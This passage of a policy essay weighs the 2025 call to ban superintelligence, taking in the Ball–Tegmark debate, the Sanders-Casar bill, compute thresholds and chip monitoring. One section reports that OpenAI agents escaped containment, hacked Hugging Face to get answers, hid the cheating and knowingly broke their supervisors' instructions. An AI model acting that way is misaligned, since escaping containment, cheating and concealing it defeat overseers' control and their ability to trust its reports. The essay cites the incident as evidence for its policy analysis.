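So Ball's worry about a monopoly is reasonable. How much it should count against a ban depends on what would happen without one, and Alexander raised this when he asked Ball why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Ball's worst case is tyranny, which he described to Shapira as a state run by the few people who control "a tool of violence", with a protected class living off its legal privileges and a large underclass with little practical freedom. He thinks many forms of regulation, including licensing, would make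 this substantially more likely.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse their scheme, because it involves centralising computing facilities and tracking researchers, but they argue that the present course is worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build the first superintelligence, which would leave perhaps one to ten individuals in control of it, if it obeyed anyone. The monopoly Ball describes would at least belong to governments, some of which answer to voters. However, several competing companies might check one another if none of them got far ahead, and a single global project would have no such rivals.

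Ball and Tegmark also disagree about the size of the danger that a ban would avert. Ball told Shapira that the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people was something like 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments do nothing. So even if they agreed that a sanctioned monopoly had, say, a 5% chance of ending in lasting tyranny, they could still disagree about the ban. Tegmark would think that risk worth taking, but for Ball the tyranny would be 500 times as likely as the catastrophe the monopoly was meant to prevent.

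Ball explained his low estimate in *2023*, an essay he published in 2026. He argues that intelligence is not omnipotence. Even a superintelligence would have to run slow experiments, find out things nobody has written down, raise capital and get past many human checks. He says he would support banning AI development if he thought an AI could master molecular engineering more or less overnight. A reply, *What if superintelligence is just weak?*, objects that to wipe people out, an AI would only have to be better than they are, not omnipotent.

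The reply has a point, though Ball does more than deny omnipotence. He relies on there being many obstacles, any one of which a clever machine might overcome. At least one of them, the need for capital, now looks easier to overcome. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported on a later essay in which Ball, by then at OpenAI, described "self-sovereign" agents operating beyond human control that could earn money and buy their own computing power.

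### "Never" and "until proven safe"

Ball said he objected only to "until proven safe" and would have stayed silent about a permanent ban. This surprised Kokotajlo, and Zvi doubted that Ball would have kept quiet.

Ball's argument about monopolies helps explain the remark, which looks perverse because a permanent ban is the stricter demand. A permanent ban needs no exemption for research, so no privileged group gets to build what everyone else is forbidden to build. People can also hold "never" as a moral position, like opposition to slavery, without having to design a testing programme.

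Ball's view of alignment gives him another reason to dislike "until". In *2023* he describes alignment as a "muddle through" problem that engineers will handle a little better each year but never solve. If he is right, and if "safely" requires a solution, the first condition will never hold, and the seemingly temporary prohibition will be permanent in practice.

However, a permanent ban would need the same inspectors and agreement between governments as a conditional one, so Ball's complaint that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign" applies at least as strongly to a permanent ban. His remark therefore weakens his more general objection to demanding a ban without a plan, because if he could have tolerated a permanent ban with no plan, the missing plan was not his main problem.

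### Values first, plans later

Alexander defended vague statements of intent, arguing that people first establish that many of them care about something and then work out specific policies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* similarly summarised his position as a defence of consensus statements that motivate others to develop the details.

Someone in the exchange, apparently Alexander, compared the Statement with the campaign to abolish slavery, and Ball conceded that the analogy made sense. The history partly supports both men. British campaigners spent decades demanding an end to slavery, and in 1833 Parliament passed a law to end it in most of the empire. The law gave £20 million to the slave owners and made most of the freed people keep working for them for years as "apprentices". The demand had succeeded without a detailed plan, but the terms appalled many of the campaigners.

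Tegmark compared the Statement with the demand to ban child labour, which people rightly made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Zvi granted this but wasn't sure it was relevant. How easy a ban is to put into practice affects whether the demand will succeed, but not whether people are entitled to make it.

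Timing is a bigger difference between the two cases. Congress passed a national child labour law in 1916, the Supreme Court struck it down two years later, and the United States did not get a lasting one until 1938. Children suffered in the meantime, but reformers could keep trying. If Tegmark is right about superintelligence, there won't be two decades to replace laws that fail. His own view of the danger therefore makes it more urgent for supporters to have a plan ready.

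Tegmark told Shapira that FLI had deliberately left the Statement vague to create the political will for experts to draft the details. Kokotajlo, who called the Statement "basically common sense," also said that it was not a detailed policy proposal, adding, "Much work remains to be done."

Some of that work has followed. Scher and colleagues circulated their draft agreement in November 2025, though they are unlikely to have written it in the few weeks after the Statement came out. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a proposal from Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, to delay superintelligence until 2040. It is hard to say whether the Statement prompted any of this, since these researchers already wanted to slow AI development, but it plainly didn't stop them from making specific proposals.

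Vague statements do not always attract support, even from sympathisers. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* describes a separate appeal to AI alignment and safety researchers, mostly outside the leading companies. Some declined to sign although they agreed with the view it expressed.

Ball prefers practical, incremental work to large demands. He told Shapira that he might have accepted a statement calling for AI laboratories to make guarantees based on tests of their models. That statement would also have left the details for later, because nobody had yet worked out what the guarantees should be. In 2026 he did sign an open letter of this kind, in which employees of the leading companies asked for tools to control the pace of AI development, as Zvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Ball evidently accepts that people can ask for something before they know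 how to do it.

Demanding a ban without a plan seems reasonable if at least one way of carrying it out would be better than no ban. The signatories didn't have to agree on which one. But if every workable version would be worse than no ban, the signatories would have needed to know that, and the vague text would have obscured it. Ball thinks every workable version would be worse, but he has shown only that some would be dangerous. His opponents have not yet shown that any particular version would be safe.

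A ban that only the United States adopted would probably fail. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba, a Chinese company with a roadmap toward superintelligence and more than $53 billion to invest. Scher and colleagues agree that acting alone is a problem, and estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. The Statement doesn't call for a unilateral ban, so this objection applies only if a government carries out the ban alone.

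### Which scientists, and how many?

The Statement's first condition is "broad scientific consensus", and FLI didn't say what that means. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, defines it as general agreement among the experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. He argues that AI policy has no established process for reaching such agreement. Bengio leads an international scientific report on AI with 96 expert authors, but its main purpose is to gather evidence and note where scientists already agree. The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI, but Bommasani considered its function unclear. So in October 2025, no recognised body could have declared the condition met.

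Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to take on the task. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, including recruiters and journalists, so someone would have to decide which of them counted as scientists. The AI industry also provides much of the conference's funding and many of its attendees.

Employees of the AI companies are the most awkward case. Excluding them would lose many of the people who know the most capable systems best, but if they were included, some of those voting to end the prohibition would own shares that rose in value when it ended. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But a reviewer with a conflict can hand the paper to someone else, whereas on superintelligence a large part of the field would have to step aside.

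The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, offers the most developed model. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors for their expertise and to balance countries, institutions and disciplines. The authors meet repeatedly and argue instead of voting. Where they still disagree, they describe the competing interpretations, express their uncertainty in standard terms tied to probability ranges, and attach dissenting comments.

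This works well for a report, which can include a range of opinions. A prohibition is either in force or not, so somebody would have to turn those opinions into a yes or a no. That requires at least two numbers, the share of scientists who must agree and how safe each of them must think superintelligence is. If 95% of experts agreed that it had a 5% chance of killing everyone, the consensus would be very broad, but it shouldn't reassure anybody. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at everything. FLI hasn't said how low those figures would have to fall.

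The share of scientists who must agree matters just as much. If "broad" means nearly everyone, a small group such as MIRI could keep the prohibition in place as long as it remained unconvinced. If "broad" means two-thirds, researchers with a stake in the companies might be able to end the prohibition.

The Statement would prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so disagreement among them keeps the ban in place. Hinton and Bengio consider the danger serious, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that today's language models were overrated and heading for a dead end, as The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported in October 2025. LeCun's dissent would have counted against a ban if the rule had been to prohibit superintelligence only once scientists agreed that it was dangerous. Anyone who thinks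 that mistakes here would be irreversible will prefer the Statement's rule.

This criticism of the Statement does succeed, because no method of enforcement would determine when scientists had reached a consensus. But the problem concerns how the prohibition would end, so it is not a reason against starting one. Under any plausible definition, scientists had not reached a consensus on safety in 2025, or in September 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. The lack of a precise definition will matter when scientists are closer to agreement.

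### Agreement about a machine nobody has built

Bommasani's definition requires evidence, but Ball says the decisive evidence can only come from building much of the system. Physicists have faced this problem, with mixed results.

Before Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, it built smaller piles of uranium and graphite that couldn't sustain a chain reaction. By measuring how neutrons multiplied in them, the team correctly calculated how large a self-sustaining pile would have to be. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Castle Bravo test. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that the designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would stay inert. The excess was about 600 times the Hiroshima explosion, and fallout killed people and seriously exposed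 more than a thousand.

Castle Bravo supports Ball's claim that theory can't replace a real test. It is also a strong argument for not running the real test until one is very sure it is safe, especially if the test could go wrong everywhere at once.

Fermi succeeded because he knew which quantity to measure in the small piles and how it would change in a larger one. AI researchers have not agreed on a comparable measure of how close a system is to escaping control. Tegmark told Shapira that American law requires a company to calculate, before it starts building a reactor, that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Such a calculation can draw on decades of experience with reactors and their parts, but nobody has comparable records for superintelligence.

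Scher and colleagues think the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only once AI is so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure. They and Ball therefore agree that experiments on weaker systems may not settle whether a superintelligence is safe. Ball concludes that somebody will have to build large parts of one, while MIRI's researchers conclude that nobody should, potentially for decades. If both are right about the evidence, scientists could reach a consensus only through a much better theory than any they have now. Bengio's hope of designing systems that can't harm people depends on such a theory.

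The condition needn't require certainty. Zvi, who supports the Statement, doesn't believe anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other things. That makes the condition achievable in principle, but scientists would then have to decide how much risk of human extinction to accept.

### Has any technology met such a test?

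A commenter on Zvi's post doubted that any technology had ever met the Statement's two conditions, and suspected that they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. The doubt is nearly right historically, but one episode came close to meeting the scientific condition. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards, before anyone had shown whether the feared organisms would be harmful.

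The biologists didn't consult the public, and they had advantages that AI researchers lack. They could work with weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories, and few of them had investors waiting for results.

Most technologies never passed such a test, which shows only that the test is unusual. Tegmark argues that people could learn from their mistakes with fire and cars because each mistake was survivable, but that nobody would let shops sell hydrogen bombs before writing the rules. He and Ball disagree about whether superintelligence is more like cars or bombs. The commenter's list of harmless inventions can't settle that disagreement, because it includes only technologies that people survived.

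### Critics who reject the premise

Other critics think that superintelligence is the wrong thing to worry about. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis criticises *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Drawing on Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of the technology industry, he argues that talk of extinction distracts people from the power that a few companies already have over computing and personal data. He doesn't mention the Statement, but his argument would apply to much of the case for it.

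El Louadi separates observable risks, such as job losses, bias and concentrated power, from speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence. He says that when people confuse the two, money and attention go to rules that nobody can design yet, the largest companies can pose as the only credible guardians of safety, and the public comes to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

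Much of this depends on claims about what AI can do. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better version of itself, which could then design a still better one, and so on. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that this had not happened in the sixty years since. He argued that human researchers had made every major design advance and that progress had followed smoothly from spending more on computing. He also argued that the returns were shrinking, noting that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose steeply.

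The MMLU figures were weak evidence even then, because scores can't exceed 100% and gains must shrink as models approach that limit. The sixty years are weak evidence too. Nobody had seen a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction before Fermi's pile, but decades of watching smaller lumps of uranium would not have made one less likely.

El Louadi acknowledged that his data ended in 2025 and could not rule out a later acceleration. Events the following year weakened his argument. By September 2026, Axios was describing a "burst of progress" that had set off a debate inside OpenAI about how fast the race could safely go. OpenAI had begun planning for Good's idea, saying in a comment on the employees' letter that AI might one day speed up the development of new models so much that the world would need to pace it.

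El Louadi also wrote that catastrophic failure rates had fallen by orders of magnitude every year, and he listed no observed case of the misalignment that worried his opponents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its model development, as Axios reported. The risk of an AI system escaping its intended environment is therefore no longer purely speculative, although these agents were not superintelligent.

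The computer scientist Cal Newport is also sceptical of superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he blames the eccentric way a few companies pursue AI for the harm, not AI progress itself. If superintelligence is impossible, a carefully drafted ban on it would do almost no damage. Newport might even welcome one if it made the companies stop pursuing superintelligence. Doubts about whether superintelligence is possible are therefore a poor reason to oppose the Statement, though they are a good reason to spend one's own time on other things.

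The complaint about distraction doesn't depend on El Louadi's technical claims. Even if superintelligence is possible and dangerous, campaigns against it might draw attention away from companies' present conduct. But this is a claim about cause and effect, and El Louadi offers little evidence for it beyond the opinions of Whittaker and Zuboff. It would help to know, for example, whether legislators who worry about extinction do less about privacy or monopolies than their colleagues.

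El Louadi's charge that the largest companies benefit fits the 2023 extinction statement much better than the 2025 Statement, since Altman and Amodei signed only the first. The 2025 Statement's preamble also lists disempowerment and the loss of civil liberties, which are close to his own concerns.

He is more convincing about how a government might respond. A legislature could ban a machine that doesn't exist yet, announce that it had dealt with AI, and do nothing about the companies' data collection and market power. That would be consistent with the Statement, which calls only for a ban, but so would passing a privacy law as well.

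## What would the prohibition look like as law?

In his debate against Max Tegmark, hosted by Shapira, Dean Ball first argued that Congress would have to define superintelligence in a statute to ban it. He expected any definition to cover machines that people would want.

Ball described an AI system that has largely solved mathematics, makes a century of progress in some sciences in five or ten years, writes code and reasons about law better than anybody, and speeds up AI research. He thought such a system would probably exist by about 2030 and needn't be dangerous, but he saw no reason it wouldn't count as superintelligent. He feared that a ban would in practice allow GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7 because somebody had decided GPT-7 was too scary.

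The word "superintelligence" has since become harder to use in a law. Tegmark complained in the debate that people stretch any fashionable term, and that Mark Zuckerberg had talked about superintelligence almost as if it had something to do with Meta's glasses. President Trump went further in September 2026, saying he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word *artificial* "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Anyone who adopts that usage will read a ban on superintelligence as a ban on AI.

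### Licences instead of a ban

Tegmark answered that the law needn't define superintelligence. Congress would set up a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), list the harms that society won't accept, and leave each company to persuade independent experts that its system was unlikely to cause them. A company might have to show that its system wouldn't teach terrorists to make biological weapons, or that the company could keep a very powerful system under control. A company that failed could try again with a better case.

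He illustrated this with thalidomide. He said it would have been foolish to respond by banning medicines that cause babies to be born without arms and legs, since the next bad drug might destroy the kidneys. Regulators instead make the company run trials and measure the side effects, and experts with no money at stake weigh the harms against the benefits.

Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American. Tegmark wrongly said it had maimed more than a hundred thousand American babies, but the true history supports his case better. Few American children were harmed because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety and never approved the drug. No American law mentioned missing limbs, but the law put the burden of proof on the company, which was enough to block the drug.

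Ball pointed out that Tegmark had stopped talking about a ban on superintelligence and was now proposing to license advanced AI. Tegmark didn't dispute this. Licensing would add the company-by-company test that the Statement lacks. But the public would have no say under the scheme Tegmark described, so a company with an excellent safety case would get its licence even if most voters opposed superintelligence on any terms.

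Licensing also has a timing problem. The FDA controls the sale of medicines, and Tegmark talked a good deal about what companies may release, but the Statement covers development. This is sensible because a superintelligence capable of escaping its developer could do so before anyone applied for a licence. Tegmark's other example, the nuclear reactor, fits better because the operator must satisfy the regulator before starting to build.

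Ball had two objections of his own. The first was that regulators rarely ask a company to prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration asks a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of the turbine blades, and about how suppliers manage risk, rather than for proof that the plane won't crash. Ball didn't know what the equivalent statements would be for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark replied that the government can set an overall target, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure, and let companies decide how to meet it. That works for planes, but there is no record of superintelligence failures from which to calculate such an average.

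Ball's second objection was political. A regulator for such a general technology would need either very wide or very narrow authority, and he doubted that democratic politics would keep it narrow. He thought somebody would eventually add a rule against models that cause job losses. AI threatens many established businesses and professions even when it works well, and Ball expected them to use the licence as "a cudgel to prevent technological change".

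This has happened with much simpler software. In 1999 the Texas committee that polices unauthorised legal practice persuaded a federal court to ban a program that helped people write their own wills and other legal documents. The state legislature soon changed the law, and the ban ended. So Ball is probably right about the pressure a regulator would face. Congress could limit the regulator's authority to mass casualties and loss of control, though a later Congress could widen it. How much this should count against licensing depends on how dangerous the systems are, the point on which Ball and Tegmark disagreed most.

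Ball would rather regulate elsewhere. He said governments inspect the restaurant, not the computer that orders its ham. To guard against AI-designed viruses, he wanted companies that make DNA to screen their orders, a policy he had worked on in the Trump administration. For most other harms he relied on lawsuits, but he conceded that these work badly when the damage exceeds everything a company owns. Tegmark asked who the company would pay if everyone were dead, and Ball agreed that liability doesn't help in that case. DNA screening helps only with dangers that require a laboratory, and an AI system that escaped human control might not need one to cause harm.

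Tegmark's regulator would still have to decide which systems to examine. He suggested any that "plausible experts think could cause harm", so somebody would have to choose the experts or set a threshold. This is a milder version of the definition problem, because a mistake would mean delay and paperwork for a company rather than a ban on its product.

### Would the Statement's definition catch today's AI?

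To meet the preamble's definition, an AI system must clearly beat every human at essentially every cognitive task. Some systems already beat every human at one task. Chess programs reached that level in the 1990s, and Tegmark called AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, "absolutely superhuman". Both fall far short of the definition because each does only one thing.

General-purpose systems are harder to judge. Tegmark told Shapira that GPT-4 was 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 was 57%, on a scale he had helped design, with long-term memory among the main gaps. Those figures date from 2025, and progress has since sped up. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of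 AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One item on Ball's list, AI that meaningfully speeds up AI research, therefore arrived several years before 2030.

The systems of December 2026 still fall short of the preamble's definition. Before a task is well specified, somebody has to decide what success means, and that takes a great deal of human thinking. The companies also still pay people to choose which research is worth doing, and they would have little reason to do so if their systems significantly outperformed every human at it.

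The definition gives a clear answer for now but will work much less well as systems get close to the threshold. Ball borrowed Dario Amodei's comparison to a driver, who can set off for Chicago without an address but needs a street and house number when he gets close. Suppose a regulator listed 1,000 cognitive tasks and took "essentially all" to mean 950 of them. A system that beat the best human at 940 would be legal. Its developer could keep later versions legal by leaving them poor at sixty harmless tasks, such as crosswords and limericks, while they became far better than anyone at hacking, persuasion and military planning.

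Ball worried that a definition would ban harmless systems, but this one could also permit very dangerous ones, because it is based on how many things a system can do, and the danger comes mostly from a few of them. Developers may also cross the threshold without knowing it, so a workable law needs one that comes earlier and is easier to measure. An earlier threshold will inevitably cover some systems that aren't superintelligent.

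### The Sanders-Casar bill

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September 2026 that bills in the United States and Britain sought a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September and released the legislation on 23 September.

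The definition seems to have changed in between. In Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered any AI system that could "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a far lower bar than FLI's, because a system only has to match people, the summary doesn't specify which people, and a broad range of tasks is much less than essentially all of them. On a strict reading, GPT-4 might have qualified in 2023, when it passed law exams and wrote passable code.

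According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), by the time the bill came out, its definition covered a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. "Exceeds" sets a higher bar than "match". The second half of the definition covers a system that is poor at some ordinary tasks but very capable at war, because it depends on what the system could do to people and not on how many tests it passes. But a company can't safely test whether its system could overthrow humanity, so a prosecutor would have to rely on indirect evidence.

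The sponsors dealt with this by also banning systems that show warning signs. According to Reason, the bill names six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits. Deployment includes use inside the company that built the system.

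The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get the department's approval before releasing them. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors' summary calls "the corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compared the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

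### Does the bill criminalise present AI?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that the bill would outlaw the AI that leading laboratories make today. Its best evidence came from the bill's sponsors, who wrote in their press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities among its banned traits. Lawyers could argue about whether doubling the pace of progress "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also bans automating research, without any qualifier.

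The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are another example, since they could both hack and deceive. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand agents escaped containment in a safety exercise, hacked the company to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide the cheating, while acknowledging to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Sanders cited the attack when he announced the bill, so he might well reply that he means to ban systems like these.

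The charge is therefore correct about the text, but it is an objection only for someone who thinks today's most capable systems should be legal. Casar appears to think many of them should be. He told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. If the ban on precursor traits were enforced as written, though, the new department would have few advanced systems left to approve.

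Under the sponsors' summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, so a company might be able to keep its model by removing the banned capability. This could work for some capabilities, but removing a model's ability to speed up AI research would be much harder, because that research consists largely of programming and mathematics, and customers pay for a model that is good at both.

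Some of the traits are also very broad if the bill's wording resembles the published descriptions. A poker program that bluffs can deceive humans, but nobody thinks it will lead to superintelligence. A court might apply the list only to systems that "could lead to" superintelligence, but a small company wouldn't want to rely on that reading when its founder could face 20 years in prison.

Reason also objected that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, people are reckless when they know of a serious risk and ignore it. That standard is reasonable for AI in itself, because developers often don't know what a new model can do until they have trained it, and if only intentional violations counted, engineers could protect themselves by not finding out. But it is harsh when nearly every leading model already has a banned trait, because everyone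 who works on one knows of the risk.

A precursor ban could be much narrower, covering, for example, systems that carry out most of a research programme without people but not those that help a human programmer. In November 2026, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI, should be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill. *Reason* found that the broader bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

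### A ban with no way out

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes the ban on superintelligence as permanent and the pause on advanced AI as temporary. The ban would therefore continue even if both of the Statement's conditions were met. Sanders's staff knew about the conditions, since their March 2026 draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres had quoted them in full among its reasons (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

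Under American law, a later Congress could repeal even a "permanent" prohibition by ordinary majorities, with the president's signature. Repeal would be a form of public buy-in, though not a very strong one, and Congress wouldn't need to consult scientists. The bill creates an expert advisory board, but only to advise the agency. Tegmark's licensing scheme, by contrast, gives scientists a decision but leaves the public without one.

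The bill lost some potential supporters because its ban was permanent. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposed it on the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) objected to a ban that was both permanent and unilateral. He was open to a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, until people had much better ideas about regulation and alignment, and he thought the country certainly needed an AI agency. His position is closer to the Statement than the bill is. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

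Sanders and Casar made the ban permanent, which is probably the easiest version to draft. A bill that set conditions for ending the ban would have had to specify which scientists must agree and how Congress would measure public support.

### Counting computation instead

A limit on computing power would avoid arguments about traits. Before starting a training run, developers can estimate how many arithmetic operations it will take, and inspectors can check. An earlier Senate bill, from September 2025, would regulate but not ban systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Congress Docket's summary, developers would have to put such systems through a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

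Scher and colleagues set a limit a hundred times lower in the draft international agreement that MIRI published in November 2025. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither, and people could keep using existing models.

The agreement's limit is so low that it would have ruled out training two models that were already well behind the best systems of late 2025. By the draft's estimates, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25, twenty times the limit. FLI's 2023 pause letter would have allowed new models as powerful as GPT-4, so the draft is stricter in this respect, although the Statement it was meant to put into practice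 is narrower than the letter.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Because algorithms keep improving, a model trained with 10^24 operations in 2030 could be much more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025. They would let governments change the limits during negotiations or afterwards. They want to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, which is well short of superintelligence. By November 2026 AI was already speeding that research up, so the draft may have come late by that standard. Scher and colleagues thought the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that further advances could weaken it.

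### Finding the chips

The limits would mean little if a country could train a model in secret. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring chips, because training the most capable systems takes thousands of specialised, expensive ones that come from a few suppliers. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track each new chip from the factory. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored data centres. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might show whether an owner was running an old model or training a new one.

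Outside those data centres, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training, and a training run might achieve half of that. At that rate, 16 chips would take about four years to reach the main limit of 10^24 operations, so someone with one legal cluster couldn't easily break it in secret. But the same cluster would take only about two weeks to reach 10^22, the level at which a run needs approval, so the rule would be much less effective at enforcing that lower threshold.

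Research is harder to monitor than chips because a new training method may fit on a whiteboard, while a data centre draws as much electricity as a town. Someone who secretly invented such a method could make the permitted 10^24 operations much more dangerous without chip inspectors noticing. The draft would restrict research on better algorithms and any other work that advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification. The coalition would check compliance partly through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers.

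For enforcement, Scher and colleagues propose export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to "disrupt" a project. "Disrupt" could mean anything from sabotage to an air strike on a data centre, and governments would surely want that clarified before they signed.

The draft acknowledges that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would lose money. It also acknowledges that inspections might leak secrets and that governments might abuse the scheme.

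They come closer to the Statement's first condition than Sanders and Casar do, since they want the restrictions to last until there is an established consensus that alignment methods work. The second condition has no clear counterpart. An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Americans could influence their half of the council through elections, but the Chinese public has no comparable means.

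| Proposal | What it would stop | Scientists' part in ending it | The public's part in ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Statement | Development of superintelligence | Broad consensus on safety and control | Strong buy-in |
| Tegmark's licensing scheme | Risky systems without approval | Independent experts judge each system | None |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Superintelligence and systems with a precursor trait | Advice only | Congress could repeal it |
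| Draft international agreement | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | Consensus that alignment methods work | Only through member governments |

### When would a country want to stop?

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere. The United States and China would be the hardest countries to sign up, but Scher and colleagues think even an agreement between them would delay superintelligence by only a couple of years unless they enforced it on everyone else.

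*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the 2026 paper on whether countries might agree to a moratorium, examines when stopping would serve a country's own interest. A small game with invented numbers shows why the answer depends on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence is. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or stop. If both stop, each gets 0. If one builds a superintelligence that stays under control, that country gains 10 and the other loses 10. If the superintelligence escapes control, both lose 90. When both race, each has an even chance of winning, and the chance of losing control is the same as when only one races.

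The table shows the average result for one country, at two levels of risk.

| Chance of catastrophe | This country's choice | If the rival stops | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Stop | 0 | −14 |
| 5% | Race | +5 | −4.5 |
| 20% | Stop | 0 | −26 |
| 20% | Race | −10 | −18 |

For example, a country that races alone at a 5% risk has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 90, for an average gain of 5.

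At 5%, racing is better whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore race and end up with −4.5 each, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty without penalties would fail, because each country would gain 5 by cheating while the other complied. If inspectors caught cheats half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 10, the value of winning the race, to deter cheating.

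At 20%, a country does better to stop if its rival stops, since it would lose 10 on average by racing alone. But if the rival races, the country does better to race too, because it would face the same catastrophe either way and racing at least gives it a chance of winning. Each country wants to stop only if the other does, like Chwe's two co-workers on the bus. Inspections are still essential, but now mainly to reassure each government that the other has stopped.

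The change comes when the average gain from winning alone equals the average loss from catastrophe. If *V* is the value of winning and *C* is the loss from a catastrophe, this happens when the probability of catastrophe is *V* / (*V* + *C*). With the numbers above, that is 10 / 100, or 10%.

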